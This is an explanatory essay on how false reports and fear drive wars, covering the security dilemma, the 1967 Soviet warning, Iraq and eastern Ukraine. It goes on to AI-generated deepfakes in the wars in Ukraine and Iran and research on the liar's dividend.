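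Fear matters most when both sides would prefer peace. Jervis illustrates this with the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a rabbit too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, played once, each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, so it would attack even without a false report.

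### One false report, step by step

Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to hold back or attack. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A. B's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 4 | 0 |
| A attacks | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. The worst is to hold back and be the victim of a surprise attack. If p is the probability that B attacks, A can expect:

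holding: 4(1 − p)

attacking: 3(1 − p) + 1p = 3 − 2p

The two are equal when p is one half. Below that A should hold, and above it A should attack.

A initially estimates the probability that B is planning an attack at 0.3, so holding is worth 2.8 and attacking 2.4, and A holds. Then A receives an intelligence report that B is preparing an attack. Such reports appear with probability 0.7 if B is planning an attack and 0.2 if it is not. In 100 such crises, B would be planning an attack in 30, and 21 of those would produce a report. The other 70 would produce 14 false reports. So 21 of the 35 reports would be true, and A's estimate rises to 0.6. Holding is now worth 1.6 and attacking 1.8, so A mobilises.

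B was not planning anything, but it sees A's army moving. Suppose B also started with a 0.3 probability that the other country was an aggressor. It reasons that an aggressor would certainly mobilise, while a peaceful country would do so only after a false report, which happens one time in five. B's estimate then rises to about 0.68, and it mobilises too. Learning of the report would not reassure B, because a frightened A has as much reason to attack as an aggressive one. A then sees B mobilise, which looks like proof that the report was right. Both countries have reasoned correctly from what they knew, and they end up with a war worth 1 to each instead of a peace worth 4.

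Suppose instead that false reports appear with probability 0.5 and everyone knows it. In 100 crises there would be 21 true reports and 35 false ones, so a report raises A's estimate only to 0.375. A does not mobilise, which prevents the needless war. But A would also ignore the 21 true warnings, and B would attack a country that had not prepared. If false reports became this common and A still believed they were rare, A would mobilise in half of the crises when B was planning nothing.

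A's earlier suspicion matters as much as the quality of the report. With the original probabilities, if A's initial estimate is below about 0.22, it stays below one half after a report, and A holds. By this logic, a false report is most dangerous between countries that already distrust each other, just as false rumours about American banks brought down only those that were already weak or fraudulent.

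Nobody can measure these values in a real crisis, and a government's members may disagree about them. The example also leaves out negotiation, allies and the option of waiting a day to see whether the report is true.

### Fear of a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the same problem during the Cold War, when either superpower might have gained by launching its nuclear weapons first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether a small fear could grow as each side worried about the other's fears. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compares this to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

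Schelling found that between two rational people, the chain of suspicion does not make an attack more likely. Each side has some basic probability of attacking without good reason, for example through madness or by mistake. If both sides know these probabilities, both attack when either probability is high enough to make attacking worthwhile, and otherwise both hold back. The threshold depends on how much a side loses by attacking when the other would have held back, compared with how much it loses by holding back when the other attacks. In the example of A and B, each loss is one point, so the threshold is one half. A false report can therefore have no effect, or it can cause a war by moving an estimate from just below the threshold to just above it.

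Fear can grow gradually when people calculate less coolly. A nervous householder is more likely to shoot by accident, which makes the burglar more nervous, and so on. Schelling found a similar spiral in warning systems. Operators who raise the alarm on less evidence catch more real attacks but also mistake more seagulls for bombers. If one side grows more afraid and starts to require less evidence, it becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side reason to require less evidence too.

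### When a small chance of massacre is enough

In the example, a country that holds back and is attacked ends up only one point worse off than if it had attacked too. A minority whose neighbours might massacre it could lose far more. If x is the value of holding back while the other side attacks, attacking is the better choice once p is greater than 1/(2 − x). This threshold is 50% when x is 0, 5% when x is −18, and 1% when x is −98.

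Writing about Yugoslavia and Rwanda in "The Rationality of Fear" (1999), the political scientists Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast similarly argued that a leader about to lose power may provoke violence with another ethnic group. Ordinary people see the violence but can't tell who started it. They may suspect their own leader and still follow him, because they could die if they wrongly trust the other group. Smith's *Fighting Fear* (2006) treats security fears and manipulation by political elites as separate explanations of internal conflict. De Figueiredo and Weingast combine them, since the manipulation works only on people who have something to fear.

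Serbs in Croatia had such a reason. During the Second World War, the fascist Ustasha government had murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs. In 1990 a new Croatian government revived national symbols that the Ustasha had also used, dismissed Serbs from the police and removed the constitution's reference to them as a constituent nation. Television controlled by Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, presented this as the return of genocide, and Serb militias took control of about a third of Croatia. In August 1995 a Croatian offensive recaptured most of that territory, and between 150,000 and 200,000 Serbs fled.

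The argument works only if attacking first actually protects the group. If a group that attacks faces the same risk of massacre as one that holds back, holding back is better in the example, however likely the enemy is to attack. This may be true for a small minority surrounded by a stronger army. Leaders can also abuse the argument, because nobody can prove that the chance of a massacre is below 1%.

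### The Soviet warning of May 1967

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. According to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, the warning came through at least three channels. It was false but believable, because Israeli leaders had publicly threatened Syria over cross-border sabotage raids and Israel had shot down six Syrian aircraft in April.

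Egypt began moving troops into the Sinai Peninsula, next to Israel, on 14 May. Within days it demanded that the UN withdraw the peacekeepers who had separated the two countries for ten years. On 22 May President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that he was closing the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships, knowing that Israel would treat this as a reason for war. Israel attacked on 5 June. By 10 June it had captured Sinai and Syria's Golan Heights, so the false report's prediction of an attack on Syria had come true.

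The false report explains Egypt's deployment much better than the steps that followed. The Egyptian chief of staff, Muhammad Fawzi, went to Damascus on 14 May and found no sign of the Israeli brigades. His superior, Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, did not react to this news, and Fawzi began to suspect that the brigades were not the main reason for the deployment. On 19 May, U Thant announced in the United Nations' *Report by the Secretary-General* (1967) that observers had also found no troop concentrations. Parker points out in *The June War* (1992) that Egypt could have said its army had deterred Israel and withdrawn it with considerable credit. Nasser closed the strait three days after U Thant's report.

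Karsh (2017) argues in *The Six-Day War* that the report affected only the war's timing, because Arab leaders' refusal to accept Israel's existence made another war inevitable. Nasser had regained the admiration of the Arab world by sending troops into Sinai and did not want to lose it. On 21 May he told his cabinet that the chance of war was fifty-fifty, and that closing the strait would make it certain. Parker, a diplomat at the American embassy in Cairo at the time, thinks the evidence also fits a blunder: Nasser believed the report at first and was then carried away by applause. But Parker notes Fawzi's recollection that Nasser and Amer had been looking for an opportunity to remove the peacekeepers since before 1967.

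An earlier crisis suggests that war was not inevitable. In February 1960, when Egypt and Syria were a single state, the Soviet Union passed on a similar false warning after an Israeli raid near the Syrian border. Nasser sent troops into Sinai, but that time he left the peacekeepers in place and the strait open. Israel quietly moved forces south. Within weeks both sides had pulled back, and Nasser claimed a victory.

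Israel also had to judge its enemy's intentions. According to *The Six-Day War and Israeli Self-Defense* (2012), Prime Minister Levi Eshkol told his cabinet on 16 May that Egypt was reacting to reports of Israeli plans against Syria, so he understood the first deployment as a response to fear. By June, however, the government justified its strike by saying that Egypt, Syria and Jordan were ready to attack and threatened Israel's existence. Kurtulus (2007) disputes this in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, arguing that the crisis had eased after 23 May, that Egypt's strongest armoured division was in defensive positions and that Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable to an Arab first strike. Karsh, by contrast, says that Egypt's plans included deep thrusts into Israel, but also that Nasser wanted Israel to fire first so that the United States would not intervene.

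Nasser's most damaging mistake, in terms of the example, was to think he would lose little by holding back while the enemy attacked. He told King Hussein of Jordan that an Israeli air strike would destroy no more than 15% to 20% of his air force. On 5 June Israel destroyed about 80% of the warplanes of Egypt, Syria and Jordan on the ground.

Historians also disagree about why the Soviet Union sent the warning. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* describes two interpretations of a secret speech by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Isabella Ginor concludes that Moscow knowingly deceived Egypt to start a war, and Uri Bar-Noi that it miscalculated and could not control its allies. The Egyptian records support Bar-Noi's interpretation. On 26 May the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told an Egyptian delegation that Egypt had achieved enough and that he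 preferred diplomacy. Soviet officials told Parker in 1990 that the report had been in their intelligence system and that senior people believed it because it matched their view of Israel.

Eurozine's *1967* traces the warning to information leaked as part of Israel's effort to build up tension with Syria. If that is right, Israel's attempt to frighten Syria into stopping the raids helped bring the Egyptian army to Israel's border. That would be a security dilemma, even though the troops in the report did not exist. The false report probably started the crisis, and Nasser's blockade turned it into a war. He chose the blockade after he had good reason to know that the report was false.

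### Al-Qaeda in Iraq after 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, American leaders falsely said that Saddam Hussein had close ties to al-Qaeda. In his speech to the UN, Colin Powell described Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian militant who had spent time in Iraq, as the link between them. A US Senate committee concluded in 2006 that Saddam had distrusted al-Qaeda and that his government had tried to capture Zarqawi.

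After the invasion, Zarqawi's group bombed the UN headquarters in Baghdad and killed thousands of Iraqis, many of them Shia. In October 2004 he swore loyalty to Osama bin Laden, and the group became known as al-Qaeda in Iraq. President Bush had already called Iraq the "central front" in the war on terror, and officials could now cite a real al-Qaeda presence as a reason to keep fighting. The group later became ISIS.

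This is only partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. The original claim that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda never came true, because the invasion removed him, but the related claim that Iraq was a base for al-Qaeda did. The security dilemma cannot explain the change, since al-Qaeda was already at war with the United States and the invasion gave it an opportunity rather than making it feel threatened.

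Al-Qaeda's growth also depended on decisions made after the invasion. In May 2003 the American occupation authority disbanded the Iraqi army and barred senior members of Saddam's party from government jobs, which left hundreds of thousands of men with military training out of work. Sunni Arabs lost power to Shia parties, and Syria let foreign fighters cross its border into Iraq. A more competent occupation might have left Zarqawi with a much smaller group.

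In 2006 and 2007 many Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq because of its brutality, and the Americans paid and armed them. By 2008 the group was much weaker, although it recovered after American troops left. The invasion almost certainly made al-Qaeda's growth in Iraq possible, but the false claim about Saddam was only part of the reason for it.

### Eastern Ukraine in 2014

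In February 2014, after months of protests, President Viktor Yanukovych fled Ukraine. Russian television told viewers that fascists had seized power in Kyiv and would attack Russian speakers in the east. These claims exaggerated real events. Far-right groups had fought in the protests, and parliament voted to repeal a law that gave Russian official status in some regions, though the acting president did not sign the repeal. But the new government was not planning to attack anyone for speaking Russian.

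On 12 April 2014 armed men led by Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, seized the police station in Sloviansk, in the Donetsk region. The Ukrainian government announced a military operation the next day. Over the following months its forces shelled separatist-held towns, where some residents had already heard on television that Kyiv would attack them. Both sides killed civilians. The UN estimates that the war had killed more than 14,000 people by the end of 2021, including at least 3,400 civilians.

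Most people in the city of Kharkiv also spoke Russian, and pro-Russian protesters seized the regional government building there in early April. But police retook it within two days, no separatist army formed, and the government did not shell the city. This suggests that Kyiv used its army in Donetsk because armed men had taken over towns, and that the prediction would have stayed false without them.

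For the men who began the takeover, the claim may have been only a pretext. That November, Girkin told a Russian newspaper that he had pulled the trigger of the war, and that without his unit the unrest would have ended as it had in Kharkiv and Odesa. Russia also had strategic reasons to weaken a government that wanted closer ties with the European Union, and it sent regular troops in August 2014, when the separatists were losing. On this account, the war was a Russian operation, and local people's fears served mainly to justify it.

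Others give more weight to causes inside Ukraine. The political scientists Dominique Arel and Jesse Driscoll describe the fighting of 2014 as a civil war that Russia then joined. Yuri Zhukov compared towns and districts and found that rebel activity was more closely related to how much the local economy depended on trade with Russia than to language or ethnicity. Workers in factories that sold machinery to Russia had reason to worry about a break with it, whatever they thought about fascists. In an April 2014 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, about 28% of people in the Donetsk region and 30% in neighbouring Luhansk wanted to join Russia, so the separatists did not speak for a majority on that question.

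Some direct evidence about television comes from north-eastern Ukraine, where the strength of the Russian signal varied from place to place, much like radio reception in Rwanda. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas found that better reception increased the vote for pro-Russian parties in 2014. The effect came mainly from people who already leaned towards Russia, while some who leaned the other way became less likely to vote for these parties. Votes are a poor guide to who took up arms, and the study did not cover the areas the separatists held.

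Eastern Ukraine fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy more closely than the other two cases, because a false prediction helped cause the violence it predicted. By Biggs's definition, it can count as one even if Russia provoked that violence on purpose. But the false claim probably explains why some residents accepted or joined the separatists better than it explains why Girkin came.

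### Can people see their own side as threatening?

If Jervis is right about the failures of empathy, people could reduce the danger by imagining how their own country looks from the other side. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested this idea in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. Answers in both countries fit the security dilemma, in which people see their own side's military moves as defensive and don't notice how threatening those moves look to the other side.

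Asking people to take the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had expected. It could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their country's identity or goals. For example, someone who considers what China's government wants in Taiwan may conclude that its aims are incompatible with those of their own country.

Abbe (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a monograph on American competition with China. American observers tend to assume that Chinese leaders think as they do, while Chinese observers tend to see the United States as an adversary. Abbe considers perspective-taking necessary but warns that it can amplify a conflict instead of resolving it.

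The results are more encouraging on subjects that do not involve military threats. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, on The Journal of Politics blog, discusses an experiment that encouraged some of its 4,788 American participants to consider China's or India's viewpoint on climate change or nuclear weapons. Those who did were more willing to support international cooperation, but the effect was concentrated among people with weak party loyalties.

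These participants were members of the public, whereas the people who order a mobilisation usually decide with advisers. In another experiment that Kertzer helped to run, groups initially gave a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and they changed their minds less in response to new information. If cabinets behave the same way, a false first impression of the enemy may persist despite evidence that would change an individual's mind.

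### When an alarm prevents what it predicts

An alarm that leads a country to prepare for war can prevent an attack by an enemy looking for an easy victory, but it may make a frightened enemy more likely to attack. The leader who receives the warning has to decide which kind of enemy sent the troops. Jervis thinks that Britain in the 1930s made the opposite mistake to Nasser's. British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had started. More arms and firmer threats might have served them better.

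A country's response to a feared attack is less dangerous when it protects the country without threatening its enemy. Minefields, shelters and reinforcements far from the border make a country harder to conquer but don't help it to invade. Schelling argued that a state can even gain by giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or by improving its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

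A state that can survive a first attack also has time to check whether a report is true. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait until an aggressor on the European continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and might have been in serious danger if it had waited that long, so it interfered in other states at the first sign of trouble.

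In the worked example, a check could undo the damage completely. Suppose A's estimate has risen to 0.6, and neutral observers who are right nine times out of ten then find no preparations for an attack. The estimate falls to about 0.14, well below the threshold. American and Soviet officers avoided disaster in much this way during the Cold War. In November 1979, an American warning computer showed a massive Soviet missile attack because training data had got into it. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned, partly because he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles.

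Checking works only if leaders want to know the answer. Egypt had the results of two checks in May 1967 and ignored both. Reassurance from the enemy has the same limitation, but it can help when both sides want to end the crisis. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he also assured President John F. Kennedy that Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States, and that Kennedy therefore had no reason to strike first.

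A warning that prevents an attack is hard to recognise as a success, because it looks false when the attack never comes. In June 1961 Iraq's prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed Kuwait as Iraqi territory, and British intelligence suggested that he might send tanks. Britain landed troops within a week, and Iraq did not invade. Historians still disagree about whether Qasim ever intended to.

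## What has AI-generated material done in wars so far?

AI-generated images and videos have reached large audiences in several wars since 2022, and some have fooled journalists, diplomats and, briefly, an American president. Nobody has shown that they changed public support for a war. The clearer danger is that people can now dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Experiments suggest this tactic can work, but they tested it on political scandals, not war crimes.

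### Ukraine: from a fake speech to fake victories

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows something that did not happen. The best-known early example from a war is a video of President Volodymyr Zelensky urging surrender, which appeared online on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The same day, hackers put a false message on the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claiming that Zelensky had fled Kyiv. The *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, notes that one pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted the video two hours after the file was created.

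The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video. Zelensky replied within hours with a video of his own, and Facebook and YouTube removed the fake that day. Most viewers could tell it was fake because the head did not fit the body and the voice was too deep. Nobody has publicly identified who made it. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that pro-Kremlin channels admitted the video was fake but boasted that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. No independent evidence supports that claim.

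Later fakes looked better and used more believable stories. In November 2023, pro-Kremlin sources made three videos in which Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, seemed to accuse Zelensky of killing Zaluzhnyi's aide. The aide really had died that month, when a grenade among his birthday presents exploded.

By late 2025, people making AI videos were inventing ordinary soldiers as well as imitating leaders. As Russia tried to capture the city of Pokrovsk, dozens of AI videos showed Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reports that they had millions of views before the platforms acted. DW, the German international broadcaster, traced some to a TikTok account that had used the faces of well-known video-game streamers. Most of its clips had only a few thousand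 views, but the most popular had over 2.1 million. Some still carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels spread deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) cites an estimate by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, of about 130,000 views in two weeks. The videos of weeping soldiers had a much larger audience. One of the soldiers had more than 915,000 views on a single Facebook page in May 2026, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). None of these reports measured whether the videos led any soldier to surrender or any civilian to give up on the war.

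Other Russian fakes show victories. Russian units often film soldiers raising a flag as proof that they have captured a village. These videos can mislead even without AI. Ukrainian officials say pairs of Russian soldiers slip into the outskirts of a village just to film themselves with a flag. With AI, a unit can make such a video without risking soldiers.

In *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, an analysis for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Bern (2026) identified 35 suspected clips of this kind from June to August 2026. Commercial detection software rated at least ten as AI-altered with high confidence and linked some to Sora and Seedance, a Chinese video generator. At the end of August, Ukraine still controlled most of the places that Russian sources had used such clips to claim.

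The clips often accompanied claims by senior officials. On 3 July, President Vladimir Putin held a staged meeting with commanders and greatly exaggerated Russia's advances in the town of Kostyantynivka. At least four suspected fake videos of soldiers waving flags there appeared that day and the next. A Kremlin aide said that Putin stressed in a call with President Donald Trump on 4 July that Russia had captured the town. Putin could have made the same claim without the videos, and it is unclear whether Trump saw them.

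Researchers disagree about who is behind the clips. Bern describes a deliberate Russian campaign to make victory look inevitable. Her colleague Daniel Mealie told the Financial Times that individual units were making the fakes on their own initiative, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Both could be right if units make the clips to please their superiors and the defence ministry then uses them. The ministry has reposted several.

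The fakes may have misled Russia's own commanders more than anyone else. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for advances encourages officers to invent them. Each level of command passes the claim upwards, and commanders then issue orders as if troops held ground they have left or never reached. In October 2026 commanders told Putin that Dobropillya had fallen, but Ukrainian forces still held their positions in the city almost three weeks after he announced its capture. In a video from the supposed capture, the flag jumps to a different position on its pole.

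Some pro-war Russian bloggers mocked the videos, but units kept making them. The Institute for the Study of War judged that a clip posted on 15 November to claim a strike in the city of Druzhkivka had been doctored with AI (Katola, *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, 2026). In December the institute said the army had reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for presenting such videos as proof of advances (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains*, 2026).

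### India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran in 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after India bombed targets in Pakistan in response to a massacre of tourists in Indian-controlled Kashmir. In one AI-altered video, the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. The maker is unknown, but the video had about 700,000 views on X, and several Indian news outlets reported it as genuine.

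X relies largely on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, examined 437 misleading posts on X about the fighting and found notes on only 73.

Much of the false content did not involve AI. The Pakistani government's account on X shared a clip from the video game *Arma 3* as footage of an attack on an Indian jet. Indian television channels falsely reported that their navy had attacked the port of Karachi. Those broadcasts probably reached far more Indians than the fake Chaudhry did, and viewers had more reason to trust them.

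The following month, Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. The BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most popular fake videos it examined had more than 100 million views in total. Many fakes showed AI-generated destruction in Israel or Israeli jets that Iran had supposedly shot down. But one clip of a jet, with about 21 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator game. In The Public's Radio's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts*, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid said that most fakes a year earlier had been still images, but AI could now produce full videos with sound.

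On 23 June 2025, during the same war, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the bombing, a network of accounts on X posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison gate, and news organisations in several countries republished it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded that an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working for one, had most likely run the network. The accounts also urged Iranians to rise up against their government, but no uprising followed.

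The prison was bombed, so the video misled viewers about how the bombing looked but not about whether it happened. Exposing such a fake can also do damage, because people may conclude that the event itself did not happen.

### The 2026 war with Iran

Fakes spread within days of the first American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026. BBC Verify found that an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire had tens of millions of views. Another, of an Iranian aircraft confronting an American warship, had more than seven million. A former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles destroying Tel Aviv.

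Some fakes came from Iranian state institutions or media linked to them. Iran's embassy in Austria posted an AI image of a child's bloodstained backpack. The *Tehran Times* posted an AI image of damage to the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain. Iran had hit the headquarters, but the image exaggerated the damage.

More recently, people faked satellite images. Companies had restricted access to real ones to keep armies from using them to choose targets, and fakes circulated in their place. DW used a watermark to show that a supposed satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar was AI-generated. Watermarks help only when the maker uses a generator that adds one and nobody removes it. Bern found that Russian clips increasingly passed the checks of detection software, although many still contained visible errors such as soldiers of impossible size.

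Donald Trump is the most senior person known to have believed one of these videos. An AI video showed the American aircraft carrier *Abraham Lincoln* on fire, and Trump believed it until a general told him the ship was undamaged. The general played the same role as the neutral observers in the example of two frightened countries, and his answer was easy to get because the ship was American.

### Why people make them

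Governments and armies have reasons to invent victories, but many people who make fake war videos only want money. X shares revenue with popular accounts in its payment programme, and a dramatic war video attracts attention whether or not it is real. In March 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a man in Pakistan had used 31 hacked accounts to post AI war videos. The man had given the accounts names like "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, the day before the bombing began.

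Such businesses can be large. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that cover the war in Ukraine with artificial presenters, invented headlines and AI-written scripts. In January 2026 one of them claimed that Russia had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. These channels do not need to take a side in the war, because their owners benefit from whatever keeps people watching, and alarming stories often do.

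On 3 March 2026, X announced that creators who posted unlabeled AI videos of armed conflict would lose their payments for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. This was the company's first rule requiring disclosure of AI content, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. Accounts could still share the videos, as 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) notes. The rule therefore removes a financial motive for faking war footage but does not affect governments or volunteer propagandists.

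Facebook's owner, Meta, replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes in 2025, though news agencies still check posts for it elsewhere. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, warned that using notes alone in other countries could harm people living under repression or in conflict, according to Al-Monitor's *What's real anymore* (2026). Platforms have responded unevenly to complaints in Ukraine. Ukrainian researchers who monitored propaganda in February and March 2026 reported at least 159 channels and pages for blocking. When they published their findings, 29 pages and three posts were gone, according to Korabelov.info's *"Draft-dodgers" and "people-hunters"*.

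### AI fakes, old footage and video games

AI has added to the older methods of faking war footage but has not replaced them. During the 2026 war, people posted images of old explosions in Ukraine and China as Iranian strikes on Israel, and photographs of a fire at Port Sudan as an attack on an American base in Djibouti. A false caption takes seconds to write, and the picture passes many checks because it shows a real event.

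Fact-checkers have mostly published examples from these wars instead of counting each kind of fake. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Sensity AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, counted more than 1,000 synthetic Russian videos, but that count doesn't show what share of all false videos are AI-generated.

Counts of false claims outside war suggest that AI was involved in a small share of them until recently. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, catalogued about 1,000 false claims about the 2024 presidential election and found AI in roughly 6%. A study of more than 135,000 fact-checks by Nicholas Dufour and colleagues found that AI images were rare until 2023 and then increased rapidly, while real pictures presented in a false context remained very common. Both counts predate the cheap, realistic AI video of 2025,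 so the share has probably grown. They also cover only what fact-checkers chose to examine.

Views are the most common measure of reach, but they do not measure changes in opinion. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts playing. One person can account for several views, and automated accounts can add more. Some viewers already believe what the video shows, others recognise the fake and watch out of curiosity, and many live in countries with no influence on the war. Views are useful mainly for comparing items on the same platform. To measure persuasion, researchers would need something like a survey experiment.

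### The graves at Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. On 7 March, Trump told reporters that Iran itself had hit the school. Four days later, *The New York Times* reported that an American military investigation had found the United States responsible.

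On 2 March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small, newly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad quickly called it AI-generated, though investigators confirmed that it was real. Others dismissed it without mentioning AI. An Indian lawyer with a large following on X falsely said that it showed Indonesia during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a post viewed more than 600,000 times. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News, in *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026), matched another picture of the burial site to satellite images of Minab's cemetery. Some chatbots also misidentified the photograph.

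Meanwhile, another picture of the same tragedy was fake. It showed parents leaning over children's bodies at a funeral, and a British member of parliament, Zarah Sultana, was among those who shared it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, consulted a forensics expert who found smeared faces and the same portrait repeated on several shrouds. The account behind the earliest known copy said it had shared an AI image "symbolically". People who wanted to deny the deaths could therefore point to a fake, although nobody has shown that it made them doubt the genuine photograph.

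Fakes also circulated in the opposite direction. Posts claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had admitted hitting the school by accident, and offered a screenshot from a Telegram channel as proof. The channel did not belong to the Iranian government, and Iran had made no such statement. The screenshot contained only text, so someone could have made it without AI.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as fake because fakes are known to be common. The people who benefit need not have done anything wrong themselves. In Minab, the people who dismissed the graves as fake had not fired the missile.

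A viewer can reason correctly and still be misled in this way. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a massacre did or did not happen. If it did, a convincing photograph would appear 80% of the time. If it did not, someone would fake one 5% of the time. Seeing a photograph should then raise the viewer's estimate from 50% to about 94%. Now suppose AI makes faking so easy that a photograph appears after 40% of invented massacres. The same genuine photograph should raise the estimate only to about 67%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a real photograph becomes weaker evidence as fakes become more common, and why independent checks of the place and time matter more.

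Such accusations have become frequent in wartime. RFE/RL's *'Not AI'* reports that after Russia claimed a town near Kupyansk, a Ukrainian officer filmed himself walking there, and Russians said the video was AI-generated. When rumours spread in March 2026 that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead, he released videos to prove that he was alive. In BOOM's *Israel-Iran-US Conflict*, the Indian fact-checking site's managing editor says the public believed none of them. That is surely too strong, since there was no poll on the question, but a forensic check evidently did not end the rumour.

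Suspicion of AI fakery also harms ordinary people. Alimardani and Rigot describe Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers decided he was AI-generated because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled, as it often is on cheap textiles, and he spent hours insisting he was real.

Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* describes imitation forensic analyses that people used to discredit authentic evidence from the 2026 war, much as War on Fakes had imitated fact-checkers in 2022. People who have learned to look for distorted hands or strange lettering may take an ordinary camera error as proof that an image is AI-generated.

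### Does calling evidence fake work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments about politicians, with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive remarks. In two of the experiments, some watched the video instead. The politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was fake. One version of the denial stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

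The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, compared with no response, in the two experiments that included video. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. An effect of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field.

| Evidence and denial | February 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Text, casting doubt on all information | +0.19 | +0.24 |
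| Text, blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Video, casting doubt on all information | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video, blaming opponents | No clear effect | +0.14 |

False denials clearly helped the politician against written reports. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal without a denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable to the politician. In a later experiment that asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, belief fell from 44% to about 36%. The denials did not reduce general trust in the media.

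The tactic mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, but they ran the last of these experiments before anyone with a phone could generate a realistic video. Only one denial worked against video, and it did so in the later experiment, when more participants had heard of deepfakes. The researchers could not tell whether this awareness was the reason, because the experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties were strong.

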